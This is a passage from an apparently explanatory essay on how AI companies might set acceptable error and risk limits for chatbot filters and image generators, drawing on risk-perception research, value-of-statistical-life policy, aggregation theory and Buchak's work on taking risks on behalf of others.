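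Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural differences in fear are largely a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's information and reasoning. He argued that a false belief picked up from like-minded friends is still false, and that it is "hardly undemocratic" for officials to ignore it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, maintained that simply dismissing such judgments is undemocratic. But they conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, "no matter how empirically misguided". A decade later, Kahan acknowledged in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* that Sunstein's interpretation had become the orthodox view among decision scientists.

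In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan also suggested that talk of costs and benefits helps people avoid a fight over values, which he thought might be the best defence of Sunstein's programme. A gun owner can more easily accept a rule that a company justifies with accident figures than one that condemns gun owners. But the company still makes a value judgment when it decides how many false alarms equal one missed harm, and the accident figures can hide that judgment.

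### Keeping the preference and replacing the belief

Both sides would correct plain errors and respect values, so they disagree less than they appear to. Christiansen and Hallsson propose separating errors from values by basing policy on the preferences people would have if they had the facts right.

In the chatbot filter example, suppose Anna and Ben both want the chatbot to refuse all questions about mixing medicines because they believe 3% of them come from people planning harm. Anna considers one missed harm as bad as 50 false alarms, so by the earlier formula she favours blocking above about 2%. Ben considers it as bad as 500, so he favours blocking above about 0.2%. Testing then shows that the true figure is 1%. Anna should now want the questions answered, and Ben should still want them refused. The company can reject Anna's original demand without overriding her values, but rejecting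 Ben's would override his.

Testing often gives a range instead of a single figure. If the evidence fits anything from 1% to 4%, Anna's answer depends on which end she uses. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that scientists have no special authority to choose within such a range, so public judgments may help to choose the figure even if policy ignores every belief that conflicts with science.

The test's weakness is that nobody can observe what people would want if they believed something else. Following their stated opinions gives weight to false beliefs, but ignoring those opinions neglects their values. Christiansen and Hallsson see some promise in deliberation, in which people hear evidence and arguments and revise their views. Deliberation is slower than a survey, but a company does not have to guess what the participants would have concluded.

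### Factual error

When someone's answer depends on a wrong number, the obvious remedy is to give them the right one and ask again. Sunstein would instead let experts act without asking. His approach is most persuasive where better-informed people of all outlooks agree with scientists, as Christiansen and Hallsson report for artificial sweeteners and mobile phone radiation in the United States.

Information works less well on subjects that divide cultural groups. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) reports an experiment in which some participants had to work out from a small table of invented results whether a skin cream helped a rash. Fewer than half got it right, and more numerate people did better. Other participants saw results about whether gun control reduced crime. For them, numeracy helped a great deal when the correct answer suited their politics, and little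 or not at all when it didn't. Liberals' and conservatives' answers differed most among the most numerate.

If a company publishes its error rates and people still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, it cannot assume that they differ only in their values, because some may not have believed the figures. It should ask people what they think the error rate is after they have read the evidence, then compare risk tolerance among those who give similar answers.

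### Exposure and susceptibility

People who see more risk because they face more of it may know something that the experts do not. In the 1994 survey, 45% of white respondents agreed that they lived with serious environmental health problems in their area, compared with about 71% of Black and 75% of Hispanic respondents. Flynn and colleagues also cite evidence that people of colour are more exposed to many toxic substances, and that lead poisoning is more common among their children. An analyst who applied the national average to everyone would be mistaken and would need to correct the estimate.

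If a risk estimate already includes some people's higher exposure, a defender of cost-benefit analysis can object that giving their fears extra weight counts the same harm twice. This objection is sound if their fears matter only as evidence of harm, but not if people who bear a risk also have a stronger claim to decide about it.

Fear is an unreliable sign of exposure. A job applicant rejected by faulty software may never learn that software was involved. If the applicants it harms most don't know about the software, their lack of concern is no reason to relax the limit.

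The case for counting susceptibility is just as strong, because susceptibility changes how much harm an error does. A wrong answer about insulin could kill someone with diabetes but only misinform a student. Susceptibility should count whether or not the person is afraid. A lonely 14-year-old, for example, may be highly susceptible to a chatbot's bad advice but not worried about it. The main objection is that a single strict limit would also block harmless answers for everyone else. That is a reason to prefer stricter settings just for the people who need them, where a company can offer these without collecting intrusive data or relying on people to recognise their own vulnerability.

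### A settled dislike of gambles

Someone can prefer a certain $1,000 to an even chance of $2,000 without miscalculating. That caution looks like a value under Sunstein's own distinction, and a limit that ignored it would replace this person's preference with that of someone more willing to take risks.

To count, a difference in risk tolerance should reflect settled preferences. Christiansen and Hallsson cite experiments in which time pressure or a distracting task made people more risk-averse, so a hurried online questionnaire may record more caution than people would show after reflection. Asking them the same question again, with time to think, would show how much of that caution lasts.

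A dislike of uncertainty also matters less when many small errors add up to a predictable total. If a filter receives 1,000 harmful messages a day and has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it will miss 50 on average and between about 36 and 64 on roughly 95% of days. The company can predict the total fairly well, so the argument for a stricter limit has to be that 50 is too many. But the people those messages could hurt still face a gamble, and the total becomes uncertain when a shared flaw could cause thousands of errors at once. Caution about gambles therefore deserves the most weight for irreversible harms to individuals and for failures that could harm many people at the same time.

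People who enjoy risk may reply that others' caution should not restrict them. They have a point when only they could be harmed, such as when an adult wants a chatbot's advice on a dangerous sport.

### Distrust that past treatment has earned

Slovic's *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* argues that conflicts over risk come from distrust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. Distrust can be a sensible response to evidence. Suppose a company reports that its filter misses 5% of harmful messages. A user who has seen the company conceal failures thinks there is a 30% chance that the true figure is 20%. She should expect a miss rate of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%. She may therefore reject the product even if she agrees that a 5% miss rate would be acceptable.

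Promising her a 3% miss rate would not help much, because a company that misreports one figure can misreport another. If independent testers confirmed the 5% rate, and she then saw only a 2% chance that the true rate was 20%, her expected rate would fall to 5.3%. Distrust that a company has earned is therefore a reason for outside testing and a right of appeal. It justifies a stricter limit mainly while these are missing.

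Some distrust is undeserved. Slovic himself blames technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust, which implies that some people would distrust even an operator with a good record. A new company may also resent being held responsible for the conduct of others. But a patient whom several hospitals have treated badly has good reason to want proof from the next one, and a company can check whether an operator left complaints unanswered or hid errors.

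### Defence of a group identity

Sunstein and Kahan disagree most about this cause. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* draws on the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, who saw campaigns such as the one against alcohol as contests over whose way of life the law would honour. People who demand a safety rule can likewise be seeking esteem for their group, possibly at another group's expense.

Kahan accepts that this makes some fears suspect. His example is patients who want to know whether their surgeon has HIV, though they accept many larger risks of surgery. He asks whether the law should still act on their fear if it expresses contempt for people they associate with AIDS. He raises a similar doubt about people who fear guns partly because they despise the individualism that guns represent to them.

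Christiansen and Hallsson consider what people would still want if they accepted the facts. A hierarchical individualist who accepted that a factory's emissions caused severe illness but still opposed any regulation would most likely be showing disregard for the people who fall ill. An egalitarian who accepted that the emissions were harmless but still wanted them restricted would most likely be motivated by hostility to industry. Neither attitude is a reason to move a safety limit. However, someone who learned that the emissions were less dangerous than she had thought could reasonably keep supporting controls because she cares much more about health than about business. That preference counts, even if her outlook first drew her to the issue.

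A chatbot company could apply the same test to a group that calls answers about contraception dangerous. If members accept that the answers are accurate and harmless but still want the chatbot to refuse to give them, they disagree with the company about what the chatbot should offer. They may deserve a hearing on that, but their objection isn't evidence that the error limit is too loose.

### Examining the tolerant

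Flynn and colleagues noted in 1994 that researchers had mostly tried to explain what made women different, which treats men's judgments as the normal ones. Unusually low estimates of risk can have all the same causes as unusually high ones. People judge risk by the examples they can recall, so an engineer who has never seen a system fail badly may underestimate the danger, while a newspaper reader may overestimate it.

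Such checks would apply to the 246 white men with the lowest hazard scores in the 1994 survey. Among them, 48% trusted government and industry to manage technological risks properly, compared with 31% of everyone else. Trust should be based on an institution's record, just as distrust should, and institutions that have treated these men well may have treated others worse. The men were also more likely to reject the idea that they had very little control over risks to their health (74% against 63%). Having real control over a risk is a good reason to accept it oneself, but not to assume that people without that control should accept it too. And if the men's status depends on the industries they are judging, as *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* proposes, their low risk ratings are as open to question as an opponent's high ones.

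The men in the low-risk group were more likely than the other respondents to agree that society may impose a very small risk on individuals without their consent (31.7% against 20.8%). About 78 of the 246 men in the group agreed, as did about 259 of the 1,243 other respondents, so more than three-quarters of the people who held this view were outside the low-risk group.

Agreeing with the statement means taking a moral position about what may be done to others, which better data would not prove right or wrong. There is a serious argument for that position, since every road and power station puts some people at risk without asking them, and a rule that required everyone's consent would let any one person stop any project. But the position is different from risk tolerance. A developer who would personally accept a one-in-a-million risk has not shown that people who never use the product must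 accept it too.

The statement covers only "very small" risks, so someone who rates most hazards low will apply it to more of them. The low-risk men were also more likely to agree that future generations can look after themselves when today's technologies put them at risk (64% against 47%). Future generations cannot answer a survey, so a limit based on this opinion would need another justification besides its popularity.

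### Demographic categories as stand-ins

None of these reasons for counting a judgment is the person's gender, race or age. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men have been targets of faked sexual images, and that a company wants to give these victims' views on an image generator more weight. Doubling the weight of every woman's answer would also favour the 700 women who have not been targets, and would give no extra weight to the 200 men who have, although they are 40% of the victims. Asking people whether they have been targets would avoid both mistakes.

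The 1994 survey shows that a broad category can misdescribe some of its members even when its average is informative. About 65% of nonwhite respondents reported serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with 45% of white respondents. But the figures for Black and Hispanic respondents imply a rate of only about 39% among the other 43 nonwhite respondents, who were Asian or American Indian. That sample is too small to show much about Asian Americans or American Indians in general. Still, a regulator who used "nonwhite" as a measure of exposure to pollution would have attributed to these 43 people a problem that most of them did not report.

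Companies nevertheless need demographic data to find problems they have not thought to measure. Flynn and colleagues tested whether income, education, politics, a sense of control over health risks and several other factors explained the differences in hazard scores. After they controlled for all of these, gender and race predicted the scores almost as well as before. A company that had recorded only those other factors would have missed the remaining differences by gender and race.

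The same applies to a filter that lets through insults only one community recognises. Its overall error rate can look good. The company could find the fault by comparing error rates and complaints by ethnic group, but not by asking people about their income or attitudes to gambling. It could then relabel the insults, retrain the filter and check whether the gap between groups had closed, without giving anyone's opinion extra weight because of their ethnicity.

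## Averaging tolerances across the population

People who agree on the facts and have sound reasons for their views can still want very different limits. The simplest way to combine their answers into one limit is to average them. But when the answers range from one in a hundred to one in ten million, different kinds of average can give results more than 200 times apart.

### Mean, median and geometric mean

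Suppose five people each state the highest yearly chance of a fatal error they would accept from an AI system. Their answers are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 1 in 450. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, is about 1 in 40,000.

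Each average is the limit *L* closest to people's answers *t* under a different measure of distance.

- The arithmetic mean minimises the total of (*t* − *L*)². This total is lowest where its slope, −2 times the sum of (*t* − *L*), is zero, which happens when *L* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people.
- The median minimises the total of |*t* − *L*|. Raising *L* slightly moves it away from everyone below it and towards everyone above it by the same amount, so the total keeps falling until equal numbers of people are on each side.
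- The geometric mean minimises the total of (log *t* − log *L*)². The calculation is the same as for the arithmetic mean, but with logarithms, so log *L* is the average of the logs.

The choice matters a great deal when answers span several powers of ten, but little when they all fall between 4% and 6%. In the example, the arithmetic mean is 0.0022 away from the strictest person's answer, yet it is 22,000 times the risk that person would accept. A log scale measures ratios, so 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are as far apart on it as 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million.

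The averages also respond differently when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 450 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Most tolerant person says 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strictest person says 1 in a billion | 1 in 450 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most tolerant person, while a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. An analyst can replace zeros with a tiny number, but the limit then depends on which number they choose. If a fifth of people answer zero, replacing their answers with one in a billion instead of one in a million makes the limit about four times stricter.

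The arithmetic mean also depends on whether people are asked for a ratio or a cut-off. Anna, in the earlier example, considered one missed harm as bad as 50 false alarms, and Ben considered it as bad as 500. Averaging these ratios gives 275, so the filter should block any message with more than about a 0.36% chance of being harmful. Averaging the cut-offs that Anna and Ben each want gives 1.08%, three times as high. The geometric mean gives a cut-off of about 0.63% either way.

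### The case for averaging

An average counts each person once, whatever their gender, race or income, so a company that uses one doesn't have to decide who deserves more say. With the median in particular, nobody can shift the result towards their own view by exaggerating. The median would also beat any other limit in a majority vote, as long as people always prefer a limit nearer to their own answer. For example, the person in the middle and everyone stricter would choose it over a looser limit.

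However, the median can be unstable when people fall into two camps. If 51 people would accept a risk of 1 in 100 and 49 would accept only 1 in 1 million, the median is 1 in 100. If two of the 51 switch to the lower figure, the median drops to 1 in 1 million, while the geometric mean falls by only about 17%.

Regulators already use a related average, the value of a statistical life, which is what people would pay for small reductions in risk, scaled up to preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the example of someone who would pay $1,000 to cut a yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which implies a value of $10 million. HSE's figure in Britain is £1 million. In both countries, a higher value justifies more expensive safeguards, much as a lower risk tolerance would.

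The Department of Transportation uses one national value of a statistical life, regardless of people's age or income. When a measure particularly affects infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts tell decision-makers but do not change the value. It is currently $14.2 million, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

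That value goes back to an arithmetic mean, which is sensitive to extreme figures. In 2013 the department averaged the estimates from nine studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, and the result was $9.1 million. It had rejected two other studies, with estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the mean to about $12.7 million.

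US agencies that tried to vary the value of a statistical life by age have met resistance. The Environmental Protection Agency caused an outcry in 2003 when it used a lower value for people over 65. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children in some of its calculations, but withdrew it in February 2026. In its notice (Federal Register, 2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from only four studies, whose samples included parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value assigned to a person would halve on their 18th birthday.

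The precedent has weakened for air pollution. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the EPA would stop putting a monetary value on the lives saved by new limits on fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that valuing those lives at zero was "unprecedented".

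### Should the value differ between people?

Sunstein, who wanted experts to regulate by cost-benefit analysis, considers using a single value of a statistical life a serious mistake. In *Valuing Life* (2004), he argued that if the value is supposed to reflect what people would pay to reduce a risk, it should vary with the risk and with the person. Programmes that reduce cancer risks would get a higher value, and programmes that mainly benefit poor people would often get a lower one.

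People's apparent willingness to pay varies. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) reviews evidence that the value rises with income and is highest for workers in middle age. One set of US estimates suggests that the value is 5% to 7% higher when income is 10% higher. At the middle of that range, the value would be about $9.4 million for someone on half the average income, compared with $14.2 million for someone on the average income. A safeguard that costs $12 million for each death it prevents would be worth adopting for people on average incomes but not for people earning half that much.

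Viscusi (2003), in *Racial Differences in Labor Market Values of a Statistical Life*, found that Black workers had somewhat higher rates of fatal injury at work than white workers did, but a lower implied value of life. Kniesner and Viscusi explain such gaps by segmented labour markets, in which some groups get worse offers than others. They report a similar pattern among legal Mexican immigrants, especially those who speak little English. A worker who takes a dangerous job for little extra pay may have had no better option, so the lower values should not be read as greater risk tolerance. A regulator who used that wage to set a value would give the worker weaker protection because of that disadvantage.

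Some defenders of the single value appeal to equality. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) argues that society has a duty to spend equal resources on protecting each person's life. Farrow's *When All Lives Matter Equally* (2021) shows that using one value when richer people would pay more amounts to giving extra weight to benefits for people with lower incomes.

But using the same value of a statistical life for everyone does not always help poorer people. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, argues that the outcome depends on who pays. Suppose poor people's average value is $1 million and the government uses $10 million for everyone. If the government pays for flood defences in a poor town, the residents get more protection than they would have bought, at no cost to themselves. If it requires safer cars and buyers bear the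 cost, poor buyers may have to pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, when they would have chosen to pay only $10. Hemel (2022), in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, also warns that attempts to help poorer people through regulation can move money from poor to rich. Hemel still favours equal values in practice, partly because of what unequal values would express and partly because agencies lack the information to do better.

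A stricter chatbot filter also blocks more harmless questions. If people who cannot afford a doctor ask most of the harmless medical questions, a limit based on the average tolerance could deny them answers they need, even though they would have accepted the risk of errors.

### Wilson's syndicates

A group can sometimes reasonably take more risk than any of its members would alone. The economist Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates covers groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. If the members agree on the probabilities and can divide the risk freely, the group's risk tolerance is the sum of theirs.

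Risk tolerance here means a sum of money that falls as risk aversion rises, not the highest error rate someone would accept. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, explains it as roughly the amount *R* at which a person is indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of *R*. Suppose one business partner has a tolerance of £1,000 and another £3,000. Neither alone would accept an even chance of winning £4,000 or losing £2,000. If the first takes a quarter of the gamble and the second three-quarters, the first stands to win £1,000 or lose £500, and the second to win £3,000 or lose £1,500. Each is just willing to accept that share, so together they act like one person with a tolerance of £4,000.

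The general result follows from an approximation for small gambles. A member with tolerance *ρ* who takes a share *s* of a gamble with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² values it at about *sμ* − *s*²*σ*²/(2*ρ*). The group does best when the sum of *s*²/*ρ* across members is smallest, which happens when shares are proportional to tolerances. That sum is then 1 divided by the sum of the tolerances. With any other fixed shares, members disagree about what tolerance the group should use. With equal shares, the first partner would want the business to act as if its tolerance were £2,000 and the second would want £6,000. Smith proves that a business acting in its owners' interests must have a tolerance between the two.

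Users can't divide an AI system's error rate in this way. If a filter misses 5% of harmful messages, a cautious user can't take a quarter of that rate and leave the rest to someone bolder. Adding up tolerances for a shared risk would be absurd, because a million people who would each accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of being killed by a system would have a combined tolerance of 100%.

When each partner must bear the whole gamble, its value to them together is 2*μ* minus *σ*²/2 times the sum of 1/*ρ*. They then act as if each had a tolerance of £1,500, the harmonic mean of £1,000 and £3,000. This is much closer to the cautious partner's tolerance than to the £4,000 they had when they could split the risk. The cautious partner would still turn down some gambles that are acceptable at a tolerance of £1,500 unless the other paid compensation.

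Consent matters too. The syndicates that Pratt and Zeckhauser describe can depart from the status quo only if every member agrees. People affected by an AI product rarely have such a veto.

### When people differ in both beliefs and values

Wilson's sum requires members to agree on the probabilities. If they disagree about both the probabilities and what matters, averaging can produce a decision that nobody wants.

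Suppose a company is considering a new filter for a chatbot that teenagers use, and nobody is sure whether it would make answers about drugs franker or more guarded. Clara wants franker answers, Dev wants more guarded ones, and each thinks there is an 80% chance of getting what they want. Each assigns a value of 10 to the outcome they want and −10 to the other, and subtracts 1 for the disruption of switching.

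| | Chance of franker answers | Value of franker answers | Value of more guarded answers | Expected value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80% | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Dev | 20% | −10 | 10 | 5 |
| Averages of their beliefs and values | 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both want the new filter, but a company that averages their beliefs and their values separately would reject it. Using Clara's beliefs with the averaged values would not help, since the result would still be −1.

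A better formula cannot remove the problem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979) is about methods that derive a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that if such a method must preserve any belief all members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another, then the group's beliefs must be those of one member, a "dictator".

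*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarises a related result that the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995. It applies when the group and each of its members choose by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and members' beliefs and values are sufficiently diverse. If the group must follow every unanimous strict preference, one member determines the group's beliefs or values. If it must also adopt any member's preference that nobody else opposes, no consistent method exists.

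Mongin answers that some unanimous preferences deserve no special respect. He imagines a poor, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Mongin calls this agreement for incompatible reasons spurious unanimity, and he thinks it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge. By the same argument, Clara and Dev's agreement does not bind the company, since at least one of them is likely to regret it.

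Stated limits can hide the same problem. Suppose one person thinks 1 in 10,000 harmful messages missed by a filter leads to an injury, and considers an injury as bad as a million false alarms. Another thinks 1 in 100 does, and considers an injury as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Both conclude that a missed message is as bad as 100 false alarms, so they would give the same answer in a survey. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the first should want the filter to block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, while the second should want it to block only what has more than about a 9% chance.

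Consistent methods without a dictator become possible if unanimity counts only when people agree on both probabilities and values. But Mongin shows that even shared beliefs can mislead. Suppose 1% of the balls in an urn are white, and two people each draw one in private and put it back. Asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, both say 1%. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, because the total is then even only if the other person drew one too. So they drew two white balls, and the true probability is 100%, although the average of their answers is 1%. Two safety testers who have each seen a different warning sign could be in the same position, so a company should ask for their evidence as well as their estimates.

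Another solution, proposed in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), is to average values arithmetically and beliefs geometrically. This keeps the group's decisions consistent as new evidence arrives, but it sometimes overrules a unanimous preference. It would give Clara and Dev a shared probability of 50% and reject the filter they both want. Where testing can settle the facts, it is simpler to correct people's beliefs first, as with Anna and Ben, and then average only their values.

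### A tolerant majority and the people at risk

Averaging people's tolerances ignores who gets hurt. Suppose an image generator sometimes produces fake sexual images of real people despite its safeguards. Of 100 people surveyed, 90 are unlikely ever to be targets and would accept a failure rate of 5%. The other 10 are frequent targets and would accept 0.1%. The median is 5%, the arithmetic mean about 4.5% and the geometric mean about 3.4%, so even the strictest of these limits is about 34 times what the targets would accept. Labelling data by majority vote similarly erases a minority's view, but here the minority also suffers nearly all the harm.

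Defenders of averaging can reply that the majority could compensate the people it puts at risk. Suppose the looser limit is worth £20 a year to each of the 90 and costs each of the 10 the equivalent of £100. The majority gains £1,800 in total and the minority loses £1,000. If the 90 together paid £150 to each of the 10, everyone would be better off than under the strict limit. On this view, a regulator should choose the rule with the largest total gain and leave redistribution to the tax system. According to Hemel, whether legal rules should work this way is a central question in law and economics.

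The reply is much weaker if nobody pays. Taxes depend mainly on income and spending, so they would not direct money to the targets of faked images, some of whom may be well off. A company could set up a compensation fund, but it would have to find the victims, and no payment can compensate someone killed by an error. Where payment is possible, the company could offer it before loosening the limit. If the 10 turn down every offer the 90 can afford, some may be holding out for more, but for others the harm may be worse than £100 a year.

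## Setting the limit by the most risk-averse

In the image-generator example, people often targeted by faked pictures would get the limit they want if the company followed the strictest answer instead of an average. The strict form of this rule sets the limit at the lowest tolerance anyone in the population states. Milder forms use the lowest reasonable tolerance, a low percentile of the answers, or the average of the most cautious group.

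These forms can give very different limits. In an invented survey, 1,000 people state the highest share of harmful messages they would let a filter miss. Two say 0%, 58 say 1%, 440 say 4% and 500 say 10%. The average answer in the most cautious age group is 5.5%.

| Form of the rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Lowest tolerance | 0% |
| Lowest reasonable tolerance, if it is unreasonable to accept no misses at all | 1% |
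| 5th percentile | 1% |
| 10th percentile | 4% |
| Average of the most cautious age group | 5.5% |

The ordinary average of all the answers is 6.8%, so setting the limit by the most cautious group makes little difference here. Groups overlap so much that even the most cautious one usually contains many risk-tolerant people.

### Choosing for a stranger

The philosopher Lara Buchak has made the best-known case for using the lowest reasonable risk tolerance. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and ease a pulled muscle slightly. People could reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should choose ice for the acquaintance unless they know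 he would take the risk.

Her general principle is to follow a person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Learning that most people would choose heat should therefore not change the decision if a sizeable minority would refuse it. This principle doesn't apply to tastes, so someone buying ice cream for a stranger can sensibly go by what most people like.

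Buchak's reason is that a bad result needs a stronger justification than a good one. If heat leaves the acquaintance in agony, he can ask why someone gambled with his shoulder. The chance of great relief is a poor answer, because he never agreed to the gamble.

Buchak does not defend the strict form of the rule. Someone who always stays home for fear of a car accident may be consistent, but Buchak considers such behavior unreasonable because it gives too much weight to the worst case.

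### Risk-weighted expected utility

An ordinary expected-utility calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. With two outcomes, the formula is:

value = worst + *r*(*p*) × (best − worst)

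*p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r*(*p*) is its weight. This *r* is unrelated to the ratio *r* in the filter example. The weight is 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 25%, so the worse outcome matters more than it does under expected utility.

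Consider a medical chatbot whose right answers are worth 1 to a user and whose wrong answers are worth −20, while not using it is worth 0. If *e* is the error rate, the two kinds of chooser accept the chatbot under these conditions:

- **Expected utility:** −20 + 21(1 − *e*) must be at least 0, so *e* can be at most 1/21, or 4.8%.
- **Risk-averse, with *r*(*p*) = *p*²:** −20 + 21(1 − *e*)² must be at least 0, so 1 − *e* must be at least √(20/21), and *e* can be at most 2.4%.

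The risk-averse limit is half the other, although both choosers agree on how likely a wrong answer is and how much harm it does.

Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak puts the boundary of reasonable caution close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. That makes *r*(0.5) equal to 1/6. If *r*(*p*) is a power of *p*, the exponent is about 2.6 and the chatbot's limit becomes 1.9%.

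With a power of *k*, the limit for a rare harm is roughly the expected-utility limit divided by *k*. On these assumptions, the most cautious reasonable person is only about 2.6 times as strict as someone who is neutral about risk. The five answers averaged in the earlier example differed by a factor of 100,000, so most of that gap would have to come from different beliefs about the harm or different views of how bad it is. But the factor of 2.6 depends on the shape of the curve. A curve that drops steeply just below certainty could also equal 1/6 at the halfway point and give a much lower limit.

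Someone who considers only the worst case gives no weight to any uncertain improvement, and so would reject the chatbot at any error rate above zero, however useful it was.

### Objections to Buchak

Critics have asked why a person who chooses for others can be blamed for too much risk but not for too much caution. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the debate, finds this asymmetry insufficiently explained. Buchak's point about justification supports leaning towards caution, but less clearly supports going to the cautious end of the reasonable range. An acquaintance whose spasm went untreated also has a complaint. Buchak replies that nobody could reasonably demand more justification than the most cautious reasonable person does. That is true, but many reasonable people would demand less, and they lose a benefit they would have taken a risk to get.

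Caution can also be a poor default for people in desperate situations. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that taking a risk for someone is easier to justify when all their options are bad. A seriously ill person who cannot see a doctor may reasonably want advice even from a chatbot that makes many mistakes. But Jonker, whom the survey also discusses, thinks people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason for caution.

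Buchak appeals partly to how people think they should choose for others. But in a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, cited in the survey, people were sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less. This inconsistency makes it harder to present the moral principle as common sense, though it does not refute it.

The principle also covers only a choice for one person, and Mogensen shows that extending it to a group creates a conflict. He imagines a lottery with 100 tickets and two equally cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok. On 89 of the tickets, Afryea gets $1 million and Beom-seok gets nothing under either of two options. The options differ on the other 11:

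| Option | Ten of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea nothing, Beom-seok $1 million |
| F | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok nothing |

Both prefer F, because it makes Afryea's million certain and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two options pay out the same pair of prizes, so a person who cares only about the overall result has no reason to prefer F. A company with many users faces a similar choice. It can apply caution to each user's prospects or to the total harm, and the two approaches can lead to different decisions.

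Others reject Buchak's wider use of the argument to decide how a society should share benefits. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that Buchak's method can recommend choices that everyone affected opposes, and choices that guarantee a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak (2026) still defends a close connection between taking risks for one person and dividing benefits among many.

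### When a machine makes the same choice many times

An AI system can face the same decision thousands of times, which changes the case for caution. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) notes that a self-driving car could be acting for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many cars at once. If it acts for the user, designers could let users choose their own risk settings, or adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude as a default. If it acts for the designers and regulators, Thoma argues, it should be neutral about risk.

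In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who settles 100 such choices at once would save exactly 100 people by always choosing the first accident and an average of 150 by always choosing the second. The chance that the second policy saves fewer people is below 0.5%.

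In another example, a car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people on average and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 people is only 0.7%.

The medical chatbot gives a similar result. With a 3% error rate, the risk-averse chooser would reject a single use because its risk-weighted value is about −0.24. But over 1,000 uses with independent errors, the user gains 370 on average and has only about a 0.1% chance of losing overall. The same chooser should therefore accept the chatbot for regular use, except in the cases of irreversible harms and shared flaws noted earlier.

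Thoma thinks both perspectives have drawbacks. Acting for individual users respects reasonable disagreement about risk but almost certainly leads to more deaths in cases like these. Acting for designers prevents those deaths but gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou, 2026), a Princeton thesis on AI in therapy, proposes that when patients' attitudes to risk are unknown, regulators should maximise expected utility for frequent decisions and avoid risk in rare decisions that affect many people.

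### Protecting the most susceptible

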